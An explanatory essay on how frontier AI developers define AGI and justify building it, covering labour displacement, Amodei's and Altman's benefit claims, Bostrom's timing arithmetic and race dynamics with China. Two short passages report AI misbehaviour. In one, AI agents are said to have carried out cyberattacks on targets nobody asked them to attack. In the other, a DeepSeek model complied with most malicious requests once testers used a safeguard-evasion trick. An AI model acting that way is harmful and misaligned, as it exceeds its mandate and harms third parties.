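# Why frontier AI developers build systems that could replace most human work, and how they justify it

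## What the developers say they are building

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Several of them have said they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what a human mind can do. Most households depend on income from work, so a machine that could do most work as well as a person threatens livelihoods, and critics have asked the developers why anyone would want to build one. Part of the answer depends on how each developer defines AGI, because some definitions come much closer than others to describing a replacement for workers.

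### OpenAI's definition, part by part

The best-known definition of AGI comes from the charter that OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT, published in April 2018. The company defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and said its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

"Highly autonomous" means that the system completes work without a person directing each step. *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on "levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), sets out a scale of autonomy. At the lowest level, a person does everything. At the levels above, AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work under human guidance, and an agent that acts alone. The paper lists de-skilling as a risk of the tool stage and mass labour displacement as a risk of the expert stage, one step short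 of full autonomy. It treats autonomy as a choice, since a company could deploy a system able to work alone as a mere tool. OpenAI, by contrast, includes autonomy in its definition of AGI.

To "outperform humans", a system must do better than them, but the phrase doesn't specify which humans. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that the comparison could be with the best person at a task, a person picked at random or some average. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's threshold to a level they call "Exceptional AGI", at which a system does at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. Employers could replace workers with much less capable systems, as long as those were good enough for their price. Morris and colleagues expect job displacement one level earlier, at the 90th percentile, which would be before a system met OpenAI's definition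 of AGI.

The charter does not specify how to measure "most", which could mean most tasks, jobs, hours or wages. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses wages. In his "Economic Turing Test", which Fletcher and Khan describe, an AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer hires it. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI, and considers it reached once AI can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

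The phrase "economically valuable work" makes pay the measure of which work counts. Morris and colleagues see this as a strength, because researchers can try to measure economic value, but also as a weakness, because markets may not put a clear price on abilities such as emotional intelligence. It is also unclear whether manual work counts. The charter does not exclude it, but Morris and colleagues took OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that the company did not mean to include it. Paid work also changes as machines take it over. *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the same definition would have fitted the internal combustion engine in the early 1900s, when farming made up 70 percent of the world's work. The comparison is a little unfair, because a tractor needs a driver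 and so does not meet the definition's requirement of autonomy. Still, machines did take over much of that work, and people moved to other jobs. A system that meets the definition today could likewise stop meeting it within a decade as the economy changes.

### Cognitive tasks and "powerful AI"

Google DeepMind defines AGI by mental ability, without reference to pay. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) define it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Under this definition, AGI only has to match humans, and it doesn't have to be able to act independently, though developers may add that ability. The authors also write of AGI complementing human abilities.

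This definition doesn't settle which tasks and which people to use for the comparison. In the Keep the Future Human essay *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people differ so much at any kind of mental work that there is no single human level, and that an AI may be far above people in one respect while well below them in another. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind try to supply the missing detail in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. They propose testing a system on each faculty with tasks it has not seen before, and comparing its scores with those of a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a similar standard, the versatility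 and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

Such a baseline works for comparing a machine with the human mind. It works less well for the labour market, because a hospital comparing a system with a radiologist does not need to know how well the median adult reads a scan. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that cognitive tests are no substitute for trials in the actual workflow, and that those trials are the ones that can help predict economic effects.

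Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and loaded with hype. He prefers "powerful AI", which he describes in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". It can use a computer in every way a remote worker can. It completes tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, "in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots and give people instructions. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed.

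None of the three definitions explicitly includes replacing workers. A system that met Google DeepMind's could replace them, but it could also remain a tool that people use. OpenAI's comes closest to implying replacement, because a system meets it by outperforming workers, unsupervised, at the work they are paid to do. Even so, OpenAI's phrase could describe either a system that is able to replace workers or one that has already done so. Morris and colleagues draw this distinction and recommend defining AGI by capability alone, because actual substitution also depends on law, custom and ethics. Amodei describes what amounts to millions of copies of a remote employee, and he accepts replacement as a likely consequence. He writes that in the long run such AI will become so effective and so cheap that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense".

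Whether AGI has already arrived can depend on how it is defined. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against six approaches to the term using sources from 2024 and 2025. He found the claim confirmed under one approach and not confirmed under three. Under a fifth, AGI is not a yes-or-no question. The economic approach, which includes OpenAI's definition, gave no result because evidence that AI had substituted for labour was lacking. A single researcher did all the scoring, so the tally is open to dispute. Aguilera Briones also describes a conflict of interest that is harder to dismiss. Whoever sets the definition also decides when a company can announce success, and valuations, regulation and contracts may depend on that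 timing. According to leaked documents, OpenAI and Microsoft once tied the achievement of AGI to $100 billion in profits.

### One job and its tasks

Much of the argument over jobs depends on the difference between substitution, augmentation and displacement. Substitution is using AI in place of a person for a task, as when a laboratory gives a research biologist's data analysis to an AI system. If the biologist keeps the same job and uses the free hours to design more experiments, the result is augmentation. If the laboratory also employed a data analyst, and it now dismisses the analyst or cuts the analyst's hours or pay, the result is displacement. The same substitution can therefore augment one colleague and displace another.

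Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that performs all the tasks biologists do, not only data analysis. It would invent new methods, and it would either control laboratory robots or tell humans which experiments to run, much as a senior scientist directs graduate students. If it directed humans, it would take over the most senior part of the job and leave them the bench work.

He nevertheless expects people to stay employed for a while. As long as AI is better at only 90 percent of a job, he argues, people doing the remaining 10 percent become far more productive and better paid, and that work expands until it employs almost everyone. Amodei makes this argument only for the short term. Even then, it depends on how much more work people will pay for. In a hypothetical case, ten biologists finish ten projects a year, and AI then takes over nine-tenths of the hours in each project, so the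 same ten could finish a hundred. If funders want a hundred projects, all ten biologists keep their jobs. If funders want only twenty, two biologists are enough and the other eight are out of work.

Even a system that could do every one of the biologist's tasks would not necessarily take over the job. Cells take time to grow, and clinical trials must meet legal requirements, however intelligent the system is. If AI is better than people at everything but expensive to run for some tasks, an employer does best to use it where its lead is greatest and leave the rest to people, a principle economists call comparative advantage. Systems also do worse in ordinary use than in tests. Morris and colleagues rated the pictures made by DALL-E 2, an early image generator, at "Expert" level, but thought the system might be only "Competent" in practice because most users struggled to write instructions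 that produced its best pictures.

Morris and colleagues list the disruption of established industries as a risk even of AI used only as a tool, so people can lose work to systems that don't meet any definition of AGI.

### How the goal arose and how its wording changed

The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than the companies trying to build it. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on military technology, for systems that could serve in almost any industrial or military operation "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". Doing work in place of people was therefore part of the idea from the beginning. According to Burnell and colleagues, Shane Legg coined the term independently in 2001. He founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010.

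DeepMind's stated purpose was scientific. Hassabis (2019), in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, described it as answering the world's biggest questions "by understanding and recreating intelligence itself". IBTimes UK reported an earlier slogan, "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else", along with a comparison to the Apollo moon programme. Neither statement mentions work, but Google DeepMind, which unites DeepMind with the Google Brain laboratory, now includes "transform work" among the things it hopes its technologies could do.

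OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and foresaw AI that would, in the extreme case, match people on "virtually every intellectual task". It wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills. OpenAI first defined its goal in economic terms in its 2018 charter. At least one early report, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), explained the definition as a wish to make machines smarter than people and did not mention jobs. It presented OpenAI's non-profit status as reassuring.

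Anthropic followed at the beginning of 2021 under Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, with a team that had worked on OpenAI's GPT-3 model. When it announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, Anthropic (2021) described large-scale AI systems that are "steerable, interpretable, and robust". It planned to make general AI dependable, but did not yet propose the country-sized AI workforce that Amodei described in a later essay.

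OpenAI has repeatedly reworded its goal. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) repeated the mission but described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement published under the chief executive's name on 26 April 2026, uses "AGI" twice, whereas the charter uses it twelve times in less than half the length. One use is in the mission sentence, now without any definition, and the other is a passing reference to "other AGI efforts". "Superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond the best humans, appears once, in a warning against a few companies controlling it. The new statement omits the charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project close to AGI.

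Altman replaces the old vocabulary with language about empowerment, "universal prosperity" and new economic models that governments may need to consider so that everyone can take part. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interpreted this as a turn from a future AGI to current questions of money and power. Euronews (2026) noted that the promise to benefit all of humanity appears in both versions. Since the mission is intact, the lower count is weak evidence that OpenAI has changed its aim. The missing definition matters more, because someone who read only the 2026 principles would not learn that OpenAI once defined AGI by its ability to outperform people at paid work.

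### The question critics ask

Three leading laboratories said that AI with the wrong goals might threaten humanity's existence, but they went on building AI. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* (2023), a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk, asked them to explain why. The post suggested reasons that would make this more sensible, such as keeping a less careful laboratory or China from building AGI first, or needing large models in order to learn how to control larger ones. It asked each laboratory to state its actual reasons publicly, along with "specific, verifiable observations about the world" that would lead it to consider stopping.

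One reader commented on the post that OpenAI had already given reasons in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where it said the upside was so great that stopping forever was neither possible nor desirable. The reader conceded that OpenAI had not said there what would make it stop. Another wanted the laboratories to separate their altruistic motives from their fear of missing out on the benefits themselves. A later reviewer judged that no laboratory had met the request.

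Developers need to justify building systems that may cost people their income, and to say what evidence would count against continuing. They argue that the benefits to health, science and prosperity are too large to give up. They also argue that someone will build the technology anyway, so it is better for careful companies to build it first. Some executives deny that they aim to replace workers, while others say that they do. Some developers accept that many people may lose their work, and propose to warn them in time and share the gains. Critics say the developers hope to capture the money that employers now spend on wages.

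## The first answer: the benefits are too large to give up

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is the fullest account any frontier developer has given of the good AI might do. He assumes powerful AI already exists and guesses what it could achieve over the next five to ten years if everything goes right. He says he usually talks about the risks instead, partly because an AI company that praises its own technology can sound like a propagandist. He also warns that everything in the essay "could very easily be wrong".

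### Five fields, from medicine to work

For each field, Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help and what else would hold progress back. An air force that is short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a laboratory full of geniuses may still have to wait for cells to grow. He lists five such limits: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around many of them over time, for instance by developing experiments that don't need live animals.

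He is most confident about biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries come at least ten times as fast, for three reasons. First, the same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Second, many could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise that it could serve as a general tool for editing genes. Third, successful projects often began with little support, so the field may have been held back more by a lack of ideas than by a lack of money.

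A tenfold speedup would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". He is sceptical of a hundredfold speedup, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. He still thinks the compressed century could let people reliably prevent and treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, and extend the human lifespan to 150 years.

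Amodei supports the cancer forecast by citing a fall in death rates of about 2 percent a year over recent decades. At that pace, the rate would fall by about 87 percent in a century, so compressing a century of progress into less time would still fall somewhat short of 95 percent. The lifespan forecast has weaker support. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing would take different methods.

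Clinical trials are an obvious obstacle. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. Regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months. By June 2026 he had become more worried about this step. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that drugs typically take seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation, and warned that without reform AI would "simply jam or overload this system".

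Amodei applies the same reasoning to the brain. He expects new drugs, finer tools for recording and stimulating neurons, insights from artificial neural networks and better therapy to cure or prevent most mental illness in the same 5 to 10 years. Conditions that may come from brain structure, such as psychopathy, would be harder. He once built probes for studying small groups of neurons, but says he is not an expert in psychiatric disease, so this forecast deserves less weight than the one about biology.

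He is less confident about poverty, because economies are complex and corruption undermines good plans. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is economic growth of 20 percent a year, half of it from AI-guided economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would raise sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 of output per person to China's current level in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, $2,000 grows to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so reaching China's level of around $13,000 would take about the full decade.

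Amodei cites East Asia as a precedent. Several economies there grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century, partly by exporting. He concedes that automation poses a problem for countries that have not yet industrialised. If machines do the factory work, those countries may lose the route out of poverty that East Asia took.

He makes no firm promise about peace and government. He sees no strong reason to think AI favours democracy, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. His hopes depend on a coalition of democracies gaining the lead in AI. If they do, he suggests, AI could help dissidents resist repressive governments, make courts more impartial and help citizens claim benefits they are legally entitled to.

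He says his remarks on work and meaning are brief because of "a lack of clear answers". He worries less about people losing meaning than about them losing income. He points out that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that they find meaning mainly in relationships and in pursuits that earn them nothing. He finds it harder to say how people would support themselves if they could no longer contribute much to the economy. He suggests that a universal basic income might be a small part of the solution, or that AI systems might run the economy and distribute resources by rules based on human values. He offers these only as possibilities, and is far less specific about how people would live without wages than about curing cancer.

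### Radical abundance and cheap intelligence

Demis Hassabis puts science first among the benefits. Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) reported that he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. His argument still rests on DeepMind's early slogan about solving intelligence and then everything else, which he pitched to investors in 2010 (McDowell, 2026).

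Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calls the result of advanced AI "radical abundance". In a February 2026 interview, described in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he predicted a golden era of discovery within 10 to 15 years, with cures for major diseases and new materials that make fusion or solar power plentiful. His main evidence is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins and whose predictions are used by over 3 million researchers.

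In October 2026 Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI in two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year. He thinks people will first feel the benefits in their health, according to a Chinese report on the interview, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The report also covers Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that DeepMind spun off in 2021, which had raised $2.1 billion in May and planned to start its first human trial by the end of 2026. So even with AlphaFold to build on, the company had needed about five years to get close to testing a drug in people.

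Hassabis has argued that AGI is valuable mainly for speeding up discovery, and less for automating everyday tasks. But he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and such a system could do both.

Sam Altman emphasises price. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* (excerpted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025), he predicted that intelligence, which supplies ideas, and energy, which helps people carry them out, would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 he spoke of intelligence "too cheap to meter", which companies would sell like water or electricity. He also thought that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world". Falling prices would help anyone who buys legal advice or software, but they could ruin people who make a living by selling them.

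### Prosperity as a reason to buy computing power

In *Our principles*, his statement of April 2026, Altman justifies OpenAI's spending on data centres as necessary to give everyone cheap AI. One of its five principles is "universal prosperity", a future in which everyone can have an excellent life. He argues that people with easy-to-use AI and plenty of computing power will create new value and improve their lives, especially through scientific discovery. For everyone to share in this, he says, OpenAI needs to build "huge amounts of AI infrastructure" and drive down its cost. He says this belief explains conduct that may look weird, such as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small".

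Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave the commercial side of the argument three months later. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), she described abundance as part of both the company's mission and "the economic engine that drives our business". As AI gets cheaper, more tasks become worth giving to it. Wider use brings in revenue, which pays for better and cheaper AI. The day before, OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent.

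A cut of that size is good evidence that AI is becoming cheaper for customers. It is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, because a company that only wanted market share might also cut prices and build data centres. Access to AI also doesn't guarantee an income. A bookkeeper with a cheap AI assistant can serve more clients, but only if those clients don't use the assistant themselves. Altman seems to recognise the problem, since he suggests new economic models alongside his call for more infrastructure.

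### The argument step by step

Amodei, Hassabis and Altman emphasise different benefits, but their case can take the form of four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI could bring vast benefits, above all by preventing disease and early death.
2. To get those benefits soon, the world needs far more skilled mental work than people can supply, so someone must build machines to do it.
3. Every year of delay costs lives that those machines would have saved.
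4. Societies can manage the harms, including lost livelihoods, well enough for the benefits to outweigh them.

Therefore, developers should build such machines, and build them soon.

The cures would require a great deal of mental work, such as planning experiments, reading the literature and writing up results. An AI system that can do this work can also do much of what analysts and lawyers do. Developers could therefore hardly offer the cures without also creating a substitute for office workers, unless narrower systems such as AlphaFold could bring the same benefits.

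The developers have given less support for the claim that societies can manage the harms. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion essay from January 2026, that it was "deeply unclear" whether social, political and technological systems were mature enough for the power AI would bring.

### What a year of delay costs

The harm of delay is personal for Amodei. He told an interviewer in July 2025 that his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 percent to roughly 95 percent within the next three or four years. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) links this loss to Amodei's sense of urgency about AI.

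Suppose 10,000 people a year develop an illness whose cure rate rises from 50 to 95 percent with a better treatment. Annual deaths fall from 5,000 to 500, so getting the treatment a year sooner saves 4,500 people, and getting it four years sooner saves 18,000. But medicine improved the treatment of this illness without powerful AI. Delaying AI leads to more deaths only if AI would have found the cure before ordinary research did.

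In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the calculation to deaths from all causes, which he puts at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year.

The result changes if building AI a year sooner leaves less time to make it safe, and so raises the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people alive. An extra risk of one in a million means 8,000 expected deaths, more than the 4,500 people saved from the single illness by building AI a year sooner. If AI could prevent every death, building it a year sooner would save 62 million people. That would outweigh an extra risk of up to about 0.8 percentage points, since each percentage point means 80 million expected deaths. No AI system would end all deaths at once, so the extra risk worth taking is lower in practice.

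Bostrom arrives at a far higher limit, because he counts years of life and compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

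(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, for whom a dangerous operation may be better than none.

Almost all of that tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give a limit of 33 percent. That is still very high, partly because the formula compares building superintelligence with never building it.

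The calculation changes if the alternative is to wait. Suppose launching now carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and five years of safety work would halve it. About 4 percent of the people now alive would die during the wait, and the rest would each have a 90 percent chance of surviving the launch. In expectation, about 86 percent of people would reach the long life, compared with 80 percent with an immediate launch. If the five years cut the risk only to 18 percent, the figure would be 79 percent, and waiting would be slightly worse. The case for speed therefore depends heavily on how quickly safety work reduces the risk.

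Bostrom includes safety progress in his more detailed models. The best delay in these models is usually less than ten years, and often zero, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. For many parameter settings, he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

By his simplest formula, it would also be worth killing 97 percent of people at once so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Few people would accept that trade, which suggests that the average is a poor guide to such a decision.

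The mathematician Olle Häggström raises other objections in *Full speed ahead!* He criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations, who would never live if humanity died out. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of everyone's death in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, and he thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom is open about considering only people already alive. In an introductory note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that choosing the best timeline overall would require weighing other important factors.

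Amodei does not take the argument from delay nearly so far, and evidently thinks some delays are worth accepting. In June 2026 he called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models, and for governments to be able to block those that pose unacceptable risks, such as helping people make biological weapons.

### Gains for humanity, losses for particular people

Even without a catastrophe, AI could make people better off on average and still ruin some of them. Suppose it makes 90 workers $10,000 a year richer and costs another ten their $50,000 salaries. The hundred workers would still gain an average of $4,000 each. Fast Company Middle East's *The problem with Sam Altman's vision for a 'shared prosperity' from AI* made a similar objection to one of Altman's earlier essays, arguing that he might be right about a bright future but the benefits might not reach people evenly.

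The timing could make this worse. An employer can stop hiring translators as soon as an AI system translates well enough, while a new drug usually spends years in trials. A translator may therefore lose her income long before AI improves her health, and she will still have to pay for any new treatment. Amodei expects competition to lower the price of new treatments, as it did for mobile phones, and he expects voters in rich democracies to demand access to them. But he calls inequality of wealth a harder problem than unequal access to medicine.

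The developers' main reply is that the gains will be large enough to compensate the losers. In the example, a tax of about $5,600 on each of the 90 winners would replace all ten lost salaries and still leave every winner about $4,400 better off. Amodei makes the same argument for whole economies, where he thinks fast growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity. He calls lasting job loss "undesirable and dangerous" and says Anthropic tries to help its customers do more with the workers they already have. But he sees a "decent possibility" that AI will cause lasting job loss anyway, because the technology broadly replicates human thinking.

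He also warns that the economy could get stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality". The winners in the example could easily afford to compensate the losers, but would do so only if a government made them pay the tax. AI companies can support such a tax but not impose one, so workers who lose their salaries have no guarantee of sharing in the gains.

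## The second answer: someone will build it anyway

New medicines are a reason to want powerful AI, but they don't explain why a company that thinks the technology could kill everyone should build it instead of trying to stop it. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that, given the risks, "it's worth considering why we are building this technology at all".

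"Governance of superintelligence", a 2023 post by OpenAI, gives two reasons for building the technology. OpenAI believed that superintelligence would lead to a much better world, and that stopping its creation would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". "So we have to get it right," the post concludes. The second reason is a version of the race argument, which holds that careful developers should go first because others won't stop.

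### Why OpenAI thought a halt would fail

Altman and his co-authors expected a halt to fail because the benefits of superintelligence are so large, the cost of building it falls every year, and the number of developers is growing rapidly. They also called it "inherently part of the technological path we are on", which only restates the claim that superintelligence is coming. They wrote that stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

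The best argument for this claim is that costs fall. Suppose a superintelligent system would cost $100 billion to build today, and the cost halves every year. Only a few companies and governments could afford it now, and inspectors could watch their data centres. After ten years it would cost about $100 million, which thousands of companies could pay, and inspectors would have to watch them all. A permanent ban would therefore be very hard to enforce, but a ban might hold for the first few years, and that delay could be worth having.

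The same post proposes an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, to oversee the most powerful AI projects. It says that tracking computing power and energy use could do much to make such an agency workable. It also suggests that developers could agree to limit how fast the abilities of the best models grow each year. Inspectors who could tell that a company was improving its models too quickly could probably also tell that it was training a forbidden model. If a speed limit is enforceable, a temporary halt may be too, although companies would have more to gain by breaking a halt.

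Even if nobody can stop superintelligence, it doesn't follow that OpenAI should build it. Nobody can stop all burglary either, and that is no reason to become a burglar. For the argument to work, OpenAI must also be more careful than its rivals, its care must affect the outcome, and it must not speed up the race so much that it cancels out the benefit of that care.

### Altman's email about Google

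Altman was already reasoning this way before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of correspondence, most of which became public through Musk's lawsuit.

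Altman asked whether the start-up investor Y Combinator should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". In the longer extract in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he suggested that the technology could belong to the world through a non-profit, while the people working on it received start-up-like pay.

In a 2016 email that Tom's Hardware quotes, Musk wrote that DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Musk had hoped OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google, Fortune (2023) reported, but he left after a few years and later started xAI. By July 2023, according to Hagy (2023), Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build superintelligent AI that would not do so.

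### Anthropic's "calculated bet"

Anthropic's founders, who had also left OpenAI, make a more detailed version of the argument. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company argued that some dangers might appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers would need such models to study. Anthropic considers the technology very dangerous, but the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 calls building it a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have developers focused on safety at the frontier than leave it to others.

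The bet depends on powerful AI coming regardless. Amodei defended that assumption the same month in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right data and enough computing power. If one company doesn't build it, he argued, others will do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw no way to persuade those countries to stop, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement.

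By September he was asking for a slowdown himself, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two new reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He still opposes stopping or pausing, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). But he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

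His position changed between January and September but did not fully reverse. In January he already saw a path to "slight moderation", and in September he wanted companies and governments to slow down together. Still, someone who considers substantial slowing untenable would hardly propose a three-step plan for it. His change of mind weakens the January claim, whether or not the plan succeeds.

### Staying ahead of China

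In 2015 Altman worried about Google, while Anthropic now worries most about the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, argues that democracies must lead in AI because authoritarian governments could use it to repress people on a far larger scale. Such governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and punish dissent, but AI may remove that need. The paper also expects AI to shape the future military balance.

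The paper also argues that a close race between Chinese and American developers would be unsafe, because companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also considers Chinese developers less careful. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

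Anthropic avoids calling this competition a race because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It wants democracies to gain a lasting lead, mainly by denying China advanced chips. In his January essay, Amodei describes such a lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully.

In May, Anthropic put the American lead over China at several months or more, and thought policy could extend it to between 12 and 24 months. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down would give safety work "even an extra year or two". If the United States slowed down alone, one year could use up its current lead, and two years would use up even the lead Anthropic hopes for. Amodei's plan therefore also calls for coordination with China, as far as that is possible. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead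 if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct", but said America also had to guard against the dangers of its own systems. He admitted that trying to do both might be futile.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in the best models would turn into military domination, when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant.

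In his June 2026 essay on policy, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. The comparison has little bearing on the present gap, which Anthropic put at several months in May. It would become more relevant if AI that helps build better AI widened the gap, as Anthropic expects.

### A race between two developers

A simple example shows when racing makes sense. Two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 100 points, and each can either race or hold back. If both make the same choice, each gets 50 points. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10.

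Racing also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both developers. If the danger is moderate, the expected harm to each is 20 points when one races and 10 more when both do. If the danger is great, it is 60 points when one races and again 10 more when both do.

| A's choice | B's choice | Points for A and B, moderate danger | Points for A and B, great danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
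| Race | Hold back | 70, −10 | 30, −50 |
| Hold back | Race | −10, 70 | −50, 30 |
| Race | Race | 20, 20 | −20, −20 |

When the danger is moderate, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 70 points instead of 50 if B holds back, and 20 instead of −10 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 20 points each, although each would have got 50 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer would gain by breaking a promise to hold back, so someone, such as a government, has to enforce it.

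When the danger is great, A prefers to hold back as long as B does too, since racing alone would bring it only 30 points. But if B races, A still does better by racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both developers will hold back if each trusts the other to do so, so reliable inspections might be enough to prevent a race.

The developers may also disagree about the danger. If developer A thinks it is severe and developer B thinks it is moderate, B will race whatever A does, and A will race in response. Amodei describes authoritarian governments as being much like B.

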